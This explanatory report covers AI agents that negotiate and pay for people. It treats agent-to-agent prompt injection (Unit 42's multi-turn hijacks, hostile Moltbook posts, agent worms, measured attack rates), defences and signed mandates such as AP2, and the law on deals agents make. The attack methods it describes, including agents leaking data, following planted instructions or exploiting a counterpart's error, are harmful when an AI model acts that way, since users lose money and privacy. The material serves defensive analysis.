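A hostile agent can begin with a question that any research service might ask, see how the other agent responds and adjust its next message, whereas a hostile email has to work the first time it is read. Each answer stays in the conversation and probably makes the next one easier to get, much as agents in the MIT tournament tended to honour offers they had disclosed.

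Agents can reveal private information in conversation even without an attacker. In simulations for *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents received a neutral topic, and some early replies mentioned a name, an employer or a health problem. Agents that replied later added family and personal history that nobody had asked for. Under deliberate social pressure, agents leaked such details even when instructed to redact them.

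Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself. The attack exploits the trust agents tend to place in agents they work with, so it could affect any system in which agents hold long conversations across company boundaries. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the attack outside its own tests. Unit 42 built both agents, and its parent company sells protection against such attacks, so the demonstrations show that a takeover is possible but not how often one would succeed.

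### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook exposed far more agents to strangers. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site like Reddit, where AI agents would post, comment and vote while people watched. It was built around OpenClaw, an assistant that people run themselves and that can read their files, install skills from outside sources and run commands. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, Schlicht wrote none of the code and had his AI assistant build the site. Meta confirmed in March that it had bought the site.

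Three days after the launch, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held 1.5 million access tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys to the agents' owners' accounts with other services, such as OpenAI. An outsider could use the tokens to post as any agent on the site.

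Moltbook closed the gaps within about three hours of Wiz's report, but outsiders could still edit posts for more than an hour after it blocked access to the tokens. During that time, someone could have planted instructions in a post that thousands of agents were reading. Wiz edited one post to show that outsiders could make such changes.

### How hostile posts reached people's agents

OpenClaw agents returned to Moltbook without their owners opening it. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the joining instructions told each agent to check in every 30 minutes by default and fetch the newest posts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, puts the usual interval at four hours or more. Either way, strangers' text entered the agent's input several times a day, alongside its owner's instructions.

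10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and judged 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were insults or manipulative rhetoric, a category that 10a Labs concedes may be too broad. Outright malicious posts, which a security specialist reviewed, made up 1.48% and included scams, attempts to steal credentials and attempts to make agents run commands.

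At a rate of 1.48%, an agent that fetched 15 new posts every half hour would read 720 a day, about 11 of them malicious if such posts were spread evenly. The malicious posts were probably concentrated, though. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, researchers traced most of the prompt injection they saw to a single malicious actor.

10a Labs did not measure whether agents obeyed such posts. Zenity Labs, which belongs to a company selling security for AI agents, tested this with a harmless request. It published posts that led agents to a web page, then counted the visits. In less than a week, the page received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. Some agents republished versions of the posts.

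In Zenity's tests, agents mostly ignored crude injections, and the posts that worked discussed subjects the agents already dealt with. Zenity also used several accounts to vote for its own posts. Following a link is a small request for an agent that is already browsing, so the result shows how many agents a stranger could reach, but not that they would have sent money. Tenable, another security company, had only "minimal success" getting Moltbook agents to run a command. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes real posts that tried to make agents transfer cryptocurrency, but Zenity had not verified that any agent did.

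*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw warnings from other agents. But a warning also comes from a stranger, and an attacker can fake one, as a restaurant in Microsoft's simulated market did with an emergency alert about its rivals.

### Which claims about Moltbook proved false

Moltbook became famous for screenshots in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and proposed talking where people could not watch. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

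People could also post on the site under an agent's name by using a simple program. Wiz counted about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each.

Li tried to estimate how many accounts were running on their own. An agent that follows a schedule posts at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it makes the timing irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals, which measures how much they vary, by their average:

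irregularity = standard deviation of intervals ÷ average interval

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores well above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

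Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent chose its own words, since an owner can schedule it to post a fixed advertisement every four hours. The share of agents that chose their own words may therefore be below 15.3%. A server that keeps failing would cause the opposite error by making an autonomous agent's posts irregular. Li found some support for the method when Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours after the breach and every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if people were running them closely.

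The debunking does little to reduce the security risk because, as 10a Labs points out, a hostile post is just as dangerous to the agents that read it whether a person or a program wrote it.

### Forged senders, hostile senders and honest carriers

On Moltbook, anyone who had taken a token from the database could post under another agent's name. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) lists fake advertisements for agents among the threats to the A2A protocol, and Unit 42 describes agent cards that copy a legitimate agent's name and skills. If legitimate cards carried a cryptographic signature, which others can check but not forge, others could detect the copy.

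A signature would not have stopped the attack by Unit 42's research assistant, because the research assistant was the agent the financial assistant meant to contact, and its signature would have been genuine. An agent that has behaved well for months can also turn hostile after its owner changes it or an attacker takes it over. The receiving agent therefore has to limit what any sender can make it do, even a familiar one.

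An honest agent can also pass on hostile text. Suppose a hotel's agent reads a review containing a planted instruction and repeats the instruction in a reply to a trip-planning agent. The hotel's agent has a valid signature and an honest owner, who may never learn what it sent. *Agentic AI Security* calls this transitive prompt injection. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, agents can store such text and act on it later, which makes its source harder to trace.

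Researchers have written instructions that make an agent pass them on to other agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to Morris II, an experiment with AI email assistants, and *AgentWorm* (2026) extended it to OpenClaw agents. Agents also repeat each other outside such experiments, as when Moltbook agents republished versions of Zenity's posts. Whether a message keeps spreading depends on how many agents read each copy and what share of them repeat it. If 100 agents read each copy and 0.5% repeat it, each copy produces half a new one on average and the message eventually stops spreading. At 2%, each copy produces two and the number doubles at every step.

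### How often attacks succeed

Measured attack success rates run from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the model, the attacker and the task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Gray Swan competition, in which each of 464 participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page. They had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

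An attacker who can keep trying can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% success rate would give an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts, and an 8.5% rate would do so after 8. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause. But many attempts came from people who were experimenting, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, so a practised attacker might do better. The competition also excluded longer conversations like Unit 42's.

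Newer models resist the competition's attacks better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fall for under 1% of them, but that a more capable automated attacker could still reliably mislead models that had seemed robust. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted poorly despite their strong general abilities. The attacker asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model may refuse less readily than a theft. The Gemini models also ran without their usual outside protections. Gemini products in normal use are therefore probably safer than these tests suggest.

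*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) also found wide differences between models. It tested injection attacks on models writing compliance documents, a task a firm might give an agent when it buys from a supplier. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injected text 10.7% of the time on average, GPT-4o 55.8%, and three small open-weight models between 84% and 90%. Sonnet 5 followed it at most 5% of the time in four kinds of attack, so its rate must have been much higher in at least one other kind.

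Attacks can also disrupt an agent's work, so a buyer could miss a good deal even if the attacker gained nothing. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judged that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average across many models. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without planted instructions and 62.6% with them.

### What defences buy and what they cost

Changing the prompt is the easiest defence. "Spotlighting" marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as information rather than instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested spotlighting against attacks that alter the user's task instead of openly replacing it. A seller's message that quietly changed the delivery date would be one example.

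| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, spotlighting | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 18.6% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 98.9% | 100% |

Spotlighting did not make any of these models worse at their normal work, but it stopped few attacks. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 reduced successful attacks far more than adding spotlighting to either model.

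Limited permissions work even when the model is fooled. If Unit 42's financial assistant had been unable to buy shares while it dealt with the research assistant, no message could have made it do so. A payment card that works for one purchase of up to $80 also caps the loss, and signed mandates can record such limits. But limits make agents less useful. An agent that never sees the user's portfolio cannot pick out the news that affects it, and many people presumably install OpenClaw because it can read their files and run commands.

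Fixed message formats leave less room for malicious instructions. If agents can exchange only a product number, a price and a delivery date, ordinary software can reject everything else before the model reads it. But then a buyer's agent couldn't ask whether a used camera's shutter sticks, and adding a comment box would let instructions back in. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) also describes attacks in which a hostile agent claims to be incompatible and persuades its counterpart to switch to plain text. Software could enforce a minimum format and refuse to switch, but the agent would then lose deals with honest agents that don't support that format.

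Unit 42 also proposes checking whether the other agent's messages still fit the user's original request. This might catch a news service that starts asking about a portfolio. It would be less useful in bargaining, where a question about the buyer's budget is on topic and answering it can cost her the whole surplus.

For sensitive actions such as payments, Unit 42 recommends human confirmation through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a notification from ordinary software. The notification has to show the actual payment, because a hijacked agent may describe it misleadingly. Confirmation takes the principal's time, and someone who receives dozens of requests a day will probably start approving them unread. Confirmation works best for a few large payments, with a cap on the small ones.

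Requiring confirmation of payments would have stopped the share purchase but not the leak in Unit 42's other demonstration, where the financial assistant only answered questions. To protect the user's earlier conversation, the system would have had to keep it out of the financial assistant's input while that assistant dealt with the research assistant.

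## Proving whom an agent acts for: signed payment mandates

A spending limit protects a customer only if something outside her agent enforces it, because a hijacked agent can ignore its own instructions. The shop that receives the order also needs to know whether a real customer authorised the purchase, within what limits, and who pays if she didn't. In ordinary online card payments, the shop usually bears the loss from a stolen card unless the customer's bank has checked her identity, for example with a code sent to her phone. But an agent may buy something while the customer is asleep and can't enter the code.

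Payment companies hope to solve this with mandates, which record the customer's authorisation in a form that the shop and the bank can check for themselves. Google introduced its protocol for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and released the current version, 0.2, in April 2026.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Mandates rely on digital signatures. The signer creates a signature with a private key, which nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that nobody has altered the record since.

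AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the customer is buying. The payment mandate goes to the companies that move the money and covers how much she may pay, to whom and from which card. Either mandate can be open, setting limits for an order the agent hasn't yet put together, or closed, covering one particular order.

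The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. The customer approves her mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software without a language model. The companies that receive the mandates must also check them with ordinary software.

### Running shoes under $120

Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy running shoes for under $120, but the pairs she likes cost $130. The agent has to wait for a price cut, so she will be away when it buys. It first turns her request into open mandates. AP2's current limits cannot express "running shoes" because the shop matches products by their codes, so the agent lists two models in her size, the shops it may use and a maximum payment of $119.99.

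The trusted surface shows her these terms, and she approves them with her fingerprint. The surface then signs both mandates. They contain an expiry time and the agent's public key, which prevents any other agent from using them. In the documentation's example, which allows up to $200 for a $199 pair of trainers, the mandates last an hour, but hers would have to last for days.

A few days later, a shop cuts the price of one pair to $115. The agent puts the shoes in a cart, and the shop signs the cart to show that it will supply them at that price. The agent then signs closed mandates for the order with its own key. These contain a hash of the cart, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone changes the shoes or the price, the code no longer matches.

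The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the customer's card details. The provider checks that $115 is within her limit and issues a payment token for this order. The agent passes the token to the shop with the checkout mandates. The shop checks that the shoes are on her list and that the cart hasn't changed, then asks its payment processor to charge the card. The processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and the processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

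| Record | Who signs it | Who checks it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The customer, or the company behind her agent | The shop | The two models and the shops she allowed |
| Open payment mandate | The customer, or the company behind her agent | Credential provider, card network, shop's payment processor | The $119.99 limit |
| Cart | The shop | The shop, when the order comes back | One pair at $115 |
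| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | The shop | The agent's approval of this cart |
| Closed payment mandate | The agent | Credential provider, card network, shop's payment processor | A payment of $115 to this shop |
| Receipts | The shop and its payment processor | Whoever settles a dispute | Whether the order and the payment went through |

If the customer is present when the agent is ready to buy, she needs no open mandates. The trusted surface shows her the $115 cart and, once she approves it, signs the closed mandates directly. These are better evidence than a set of limits, because she saw the exact shoes and price. They are also less necessary, since AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* says an ordinary online checkout can often replace them. Mandates matter most when the customer is away, and Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents such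 purchases as a main addition in version 0.2.

A seller that cannot tell whether an order fits the customer's wishes can ask her to come back. In an example from the first version of AP2, a customer wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000. The seller finds three kinds of seat that qualify and asks her to choose one.

### Whose signature is it?

AP2 lets the open mandate carry either of two signatures. The first comes from a digital credential issued to the customer by an organization that shops trust, such as a bank. She signs by giving her approval, and she can use the same credential with many different agents. The second comes from the company that provides the agent, which shows her the terms on its own trusted surface and signs for her.

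The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but it gives the shop weaker evidence. The signature proves only that the agent's provider vouches for the customer's approval, so the shop has to rely on the provider's word that she gave it. Neither arrangement proves her other claims about her identity. Her bank may have checked her passport when she opened the account, but the signature adds nothing to that check.

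### Stolen keys

A stolen payment token should be of little use, because it pays for only one order. A thief who has the agent's key and an open mandate can do more, but can buy only the listed shoes from the listed shops before the mandate expires. However, AP2 does not yet define a limit on the delivery address, so the thief could have the shoes sent elsewhere unless the shop or the agent's software checks the address separately.

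The key that signs for the customer is more valuable. Someone who controls it can write new mandates that pass every check, because a signature shows which key approved the purchase but not who used it. When such a key is stolen, the first version of AP2 suggests examining how the person signed in and approved the mandate. If the agent's provider signs for its customers, a thief with the provider's key might approve purchases in many people's names. AP2 requires the provider to keep that key where the agent cannot reach it.

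### Bad purchases within the limits

A tricked agent can make a poor purchase without breaking any rule. Suppose the other approved pair costs $80 elsewhere, and an instruction hidden on a product page steers the agent to the $115 pair. The customer loses up to $35, and every signature is valid. The records may count against her, because they show that she approved both pairs. According to AP2, her limits cap the loss. Tighter limits reduce the possible loss but also leave the agent fewer bargains to find.

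The limits have gaps too. The agent writes the list of acceptable shoes, and each entry has a title for the customer to read and a code for the shop. The matching rule compares only the codes. A hijacked agent could put the title of the pair she wants next to the code for another pair, and she would approve it without noticing. A trusted surface that looked up each code in the shop's catalogue would catch this. Otherwise she would discover the mismatch only afterwards, though the signed record would support her complaint.

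An agent could also use the same mandate at two shops at once. Each order would be under $119.99, but the customer would pay for two pairs. AP2 requires the agent's ordinary software to wait for a rejection before signing again. It lets credential providers and networks refuse a second order but doesn't require them to.

Under AP2 the agent also drafts the payment mandate. Unless its developer hides the $119.99 from the language model, the agent may reveal it or treat it as a target price, as agents did in the bargaining experiments.

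### Misunderstood instructions

If the agent buys shoes that are not on the list the user signed, the shop should have rejected the order, and anyone can see the error by comparing the mandate with the cart. The signed records are less useful if the agent misunderstood the request before she signed. Suppose she wanted shoes for road running and the agent listed two trail models. If she approved them, perhaps because the product titles meant little to her, the purchase matches her mandate and the records don't show the mistake.

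The same applies when the customer approves a cart in person. The first version of AP2 gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the customer approves the cart anyway, her signature is the key evidence, and it favours the shop. A signature can prove that the purchase matched the record, but not that the record reflected what she meant.

The first version also kept the agent's plain-language account of the request, which might have helped to show where the misunderstanding began. Version 0.2 defines limits that software can check more easily, but it leaves out that account. Laurence Booth, who runs the British payments company Trust Payments, called establishing what a customer actually wanted one of the industry's hardest questions, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

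### Shops that don't deliver

Signatures help the customer most before a dispute over delivery begins. Because the shop has signed the cart, it cannot later deny the price or any return terms the cart includes. The shop's signed receipt gives the order number, and the processor's receipt shows whether the payment went through.

None of these records shows what the customer received. The first version of AP2 would compare the mandate and proof of payment with the shop's confirmation of shipping, or the lack of one. That helps when a shop sends nothing, but a shop that posts an empty box will have a tracking number, and the customer will have to argue about the contents, as with any other online purchase.

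### Who bears the loss

AP2 supplies evidence, and each payment network decides who pays. In non-binding guidance, AP2's designers suggest staying close to existing dispute procedures and, in most cases, holding the customer, the shop or the bank that issued the card responsible. They would hold the agent responsible only when its own wrong decision caused the loss. An agent has no money, so in practice the company that runs it would presumably pay.

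American Express has announced that it plans to protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error if the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. Customers must first try to return the goods where possible. According to terms quoted by ABC Money, they may get nothing if their instruction was subjective, such as asking for the "best" item or a "really nice" one. An instruction to spend "under $120" would qualify for protection, but asking for something "comfortable" probably wouldn't.

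American Express often issues the card as well as running the network, so it can promise this largely by itself. With Visa and Mastercard, a separate bank usually issues the card, and the network has to divide the loss between that bank, the shop's side and perhaps the agent's provider. The cost of an agent's mistakes therefore depends partly on which card the customer gives it, and few customers are likely to know this when they choose one.

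### Competing schemes and common standards

Several other companies have their own schemes, some for different purposes. Eco, a payments company, classes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and AP2 as ways to authorise purchases, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, as a way to handle the checkout. A shop might therefore use a checkout protocol to build the cart and an authorisation protocol to confirm that the agent may pay.

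Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says AP2 defines how the parties create and share an authorisation, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The proof links the customer to a key, usually on her device, and banks, networks and shops can each check it without relying on another company's private logs. Verifiable Intent works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it.

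In April 2026, Google and Mastercard gave AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for passkeys, which replace passwords with keys stored on a person's device. According to PYMNTS, one FIDO working group will develop the two schemes into common specifications for payments, and another will work on how people delegate tasks to agents securely.

American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence in October 2026. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains that the bank that issued the customer's card receives her approved instructions before the agent buys anything. Those instructions set the limits of the payment credential the agent uses. In AP2, by contrast, the bank may first learn of the purchase when the payment request arrives.

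When a spending limit covers several purchases, someone has to keep a running total. If a customer allows $200 a month for sports gear, two shops could each accept a $120 order without knowing about the other. EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has proposed "Intent Services", a shared record that shops, banks and networks could consult before, during and after a purchase. It has also suggested standard ways to identify agents and to mark the payments they make. The draft proposal was open for comments until 30 September 2026.

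### Live use in late 2026

Most of this is still in preparation. AP2's documentation offers sample agents that pay through mock payment providers, and describes purchases by fully independent agents as coming in the "near future". American Express said in October that nobody was using its framework live yet. Google, Mastercard and Visa are still developing their programmes, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. Visa is further along with payments themselves and announced live transactions by agents in July, but a live payment doesn't show that the shop checked a signed mandate.

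AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It requires payment limits in whole cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. A program that read a $120 limit as 120 cents would refuse any shoes over $1.20. That mistake would be easy to spot, but one that raised a limit a hundredfold would be more serious.

Meanwhile, agents are buying without mandates. Birch reports that 10 million people in the United States downloaded Meta's Muse within 40 days, and that its purchases average more than $200. Muse's orders, like most agent orders on Forter's network, go through a shop's ordinary web pages, where the shop doesn't sign a cart for the agent or ask for proof of the agent's limits. Shops may have little reason to add mandates if agents can buy without them, at least until fraud or disputes make the extra evidence worth collecting.

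### Who sees the mandates, and whom they leave out

A signed record of what someone wants, how much they would pay and when is valuable to sellers, so AP2 limits what each company sees. The shop receives the list of goods but not the payment limit, and the agent can hide any items on the list that the shop doesn't need to check. The companies that handle the payment see the amount and the shop, but usually not what was bought.

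In one example from the first version of AP2, a shopper wants an out-of-stock green jacket and signs a statement that she would pay up to 20% more. The seller's agent reads it and makes a higher offer, so the shopper has told the seller her reservation price. Version 0.2 improves on this by putting the price limit in the payment mandate, but a shop that acts as its own payment processor, as AP2 allows, could still see it. Such a shop could learn that the limit was $119.99 after fixing the price at $115, and use that information in the next sale.

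The protocol also cannot stop companies from sharing mandates under separate agreements. Sending the instructions to the bank early, as American Express proposes, would help the bank block a wrong purchase, but could also reveal purchases the customer considered and never made. EMVCo's shared record would carry a similar risk, depending on who may consult it and how long it is kept.

The payment networks would also gain power. They write the rules on losses, so they can decide which agents are safe for a customer to use. American Express's protection covers only registered agents, and the first version of AP2 expected companies to start with hand-picked lists of trusted agents. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* points out that the donation also helps to keep Google at the centre of the field.

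Google replies that FIDO's ownership keeps AP2 independent of any one platform. The design also allows for bank transfers and digital currencies, so card companies need not control every payment. Open specifications make it easier for a new company to build an agent, but they don't oblige a bank or shop to accept it. A start-up that isn't on any list could follow every rule and still be unable to buy anything.

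Mandates could also shut out people who have no bank account, or whose phone is too old to store a key securely, because they may be unable to sign. Small shops would have to produce signed carts and check signatures, though AP2 lets them hand the checking to their payment processor. The designers argue that a common standard would cost small shops less than a separate connection for every agent. That saving depends on shops needing only one standard, but PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are working to make their protocols compatible.

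A shop that doesn't support mandates can tell the agent so, and the customer can still buy the shoes by paying in the ordinary way, though less conveniently. This fallback would serve her less well if shops started to reserve their best prices for agents with credentials.

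## Whom an agent's deal binds, and who may refuse an agent

A signed mandate shows what a customer approved, but a court may still have to decide whether she must pay for a deal her agent made, or whether a shop had to deal with her agent. Legislators and courts have dealt with contracts between programs for more than twenty years, so Anthropic went too far when it wrote, at the end of its account of Project Deal, that the legal and policy frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Legislators and courts have said much less about programs that misjudge what their principals want. Until August 2026, no federal appeals court in the United States had ruled on whether a user's agent may enter a site that refuses it.

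### Two programs and a price 250 times too high

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a contract made by two trading programs at an absurd price was binding. Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies and placed most of the standing offers there itself, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. B2C2 traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The software normally set its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. It would have stalled with too few offers, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one unit of Ether, another digital currency.

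In April 2017, the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program, which stopped placing offers. Six days later, hardly any offers were left. The exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed Ether as possibly unable to repay it, and bought Ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 Bitcoin per Ether, it would have received about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms said that filled orders were irreversible.

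Four of the five judges sided with B2C2 on the contract. They held that it was formed when one program accepted the other's offer, even though nobody on either side had known that the trades would happen or on what terms. They drew on an English case from 2007, in which a court held that insurers were bound by policies a shared computer system had issued without notifying them.

Quoine's main defence was that its customers had made a mistake. Courts seldom undo a contract for this reason. Under Singapore's common law, the mistake has to concern a basic term, and the other side must have known about it. A more flexible rule can apply if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Since B2C2's software could not know anything, the judges asked whether its programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he set the fallback price that only a mistaken trader would accept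 it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, because otherwise a firm could avoid the rule by leaving its software to trade unattended.

Boonen had set the fallback mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he thought such a trade was unlikely. The next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts had already been made. The majority also thought that the customers' mistake was about whether the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades.

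Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and Boonen's email showed the answer. Reversing the trades would not have harmed B2C2 or anyone else. Mance accepted that a court could refuse to reverse them if B2C2's software had already resold the Bitcoin to an innocent buyer. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and did not think that people who trade through them accept whatever a malfunction produces.

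Quoine could have avoided the dispute with a clearer contract. It had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but had not given users enough notice for the warning to become part of their agreement. A marketplace for AI agents could put such a rule in its terms from the start.

### Who programmed a language model?

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen chose the figure of 10 Bitcoin, so it made sense to ask him why. But when a language model offers $80 for a camera, nobody has chosen that figure. One company trained the model, another may have built the shopping service, and the principal wrote the instructions, but probably none of them ever thought about this camera or this price.

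If a court asked what each of them knew, the answer would nearly always be nothing, and the deal would stand however serious one side's mistake. The trial judge in *Quoine* anticipated this problem and expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

The test still works when someone's purpose is written down. In the MIT tournament, Pungas instructed his agent to trick its counterparts into listing their best offers. A court that read those instructions could easily tell what he intended, though it might treat the case as deception rather than mistake. The majority also considered what people learn later, and this applies to language models too. A seller who notices that buyers' agents keep misreading a price per item as a price per box, and leaves his agent running to profit from it, is knowingly exploiting their mistake.

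A language model may also notice the error itself. For example, a seller's agent might write in its reasoning that the buyer must have misread the price, and then accept the offer. B2C2's software couldn't notice errors in this way, so the Singapore judges had no reason to consider the possibility. The law usually treats what a human employee learns at work as known to the employer. If courts ignored an agent's written reasoning, firms could profit from errors that their agents had noticed but no person had. But the reasoning doesn't always show why a model acted, so it is weaker evidence than an employee's admission.

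Mance's test is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't depend on how the program works or who wrote it. But it applies only when anyone would recognise the price as wrong. A price 250 times the market rate meets that condition, while Rowan's $65 for a folding bicycle in Project Deal doesn't, even though Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38.

### American and international rules on electronic agents

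In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. This seems to cover two language models negotiating the sale of a camera. The drafters had ordinary software in mind, but they noted in their commentary that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

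Under Section 10, a woman who orders 100 lamps from a shop's automated website when she meant to order 10 can cancel if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She has to tell the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the lamps, and not have used or benefited from them.

The rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program. When her own agent orders the 100 lamps from the shop's agent, no individual is dealing with the shop's program, so she probably cannot use the rule. Her lawyer could argue that the agent is only her tool, so its error is hers. Even then, many checkouts have a page for reviewing orders, and the shop could say that this gave her a chance to correct the error, although only her agent saw the page. Without the rule, she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, and would probably need to prove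 what the seller knew.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template and has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system, unless the parties agree otherwise. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

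This suits language models better than the Singapore test, because it concerns the systems' users rather than their programmers. It might also have helped Quoine's customers, who would not have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. A court would still have had to decide whether it mattered that B2C2 learned of the trades only the next morning.

### Told to spend $50, agreed to $80

Suppose a woman tells her agent to spend no more than $50 on a used camera, and it agrees to pay $80. If a human assistant had done this, a court would apply the law of agency. A principal has to honour deals she authorised and deals she led the other side to believe she had authorised. Her $50 limit doesn't help her if the seller had no way of knowing about it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court might treat it as a tool. That would probably be no better for her, because the offer would count as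 her own.

The table applies the other rules, assuming that the seller did not know about her limit and that such cameras often sell for around $80.

| Rule | What it depends on | Could she escape the deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore majority | What the programmer knew or should have known | Almost certainly not |
| Mance's dissent | Whether any reasonable trader would see an obvious error | Not at $80, but probably at $8,000 |
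| American correction rule | A slip by an individual dealing with the seller's program | Probably not, since her agent made the error |
| UNCITRAL model law | Whether the seller should have known that she didn't expect the action | No |
| European and British right to cancel | Whether she bought online from a business | Usually, within 14 days |

The right to cancel is a buyer's best protection, because she doesn't have to explain herself or prove a mistake. In the European Union and Britain, someone who buys goods online from a business can normally return them within 14 days of delivery, though she may have to pay the postage. The rule doesn't cover some goods, such as those made to order, or purchases from a private seller, which a used camera might well be. American law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so an American buyer depends more on the shop's returns policy.

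She might also ask her card company to cancel the charge. American law limits what a credit-card holder owes for unauthorised use, but use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone who gave her agent the card number would find that hard to show. It would be harder still at a shop such as Target, whose terms treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the shopper.

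Her position would be much stronger if the seller had known about the $50 limit. A seller's agent that has read "my limit is $50" and then accepts $80 should realise that something has gone wrong. Hiding the limit usually gets a buyer a better price, but it leaves her with less protection when her agent overspends.

She may have a better claim against the agent's provider if its software ignored a clear limit. But the provider's terms may exclude such claims, and few people would go to court over $30. For small purchases, a spending cap in the payment software protects buyers better than any of these rules.

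### Amazon's case against Perplexity

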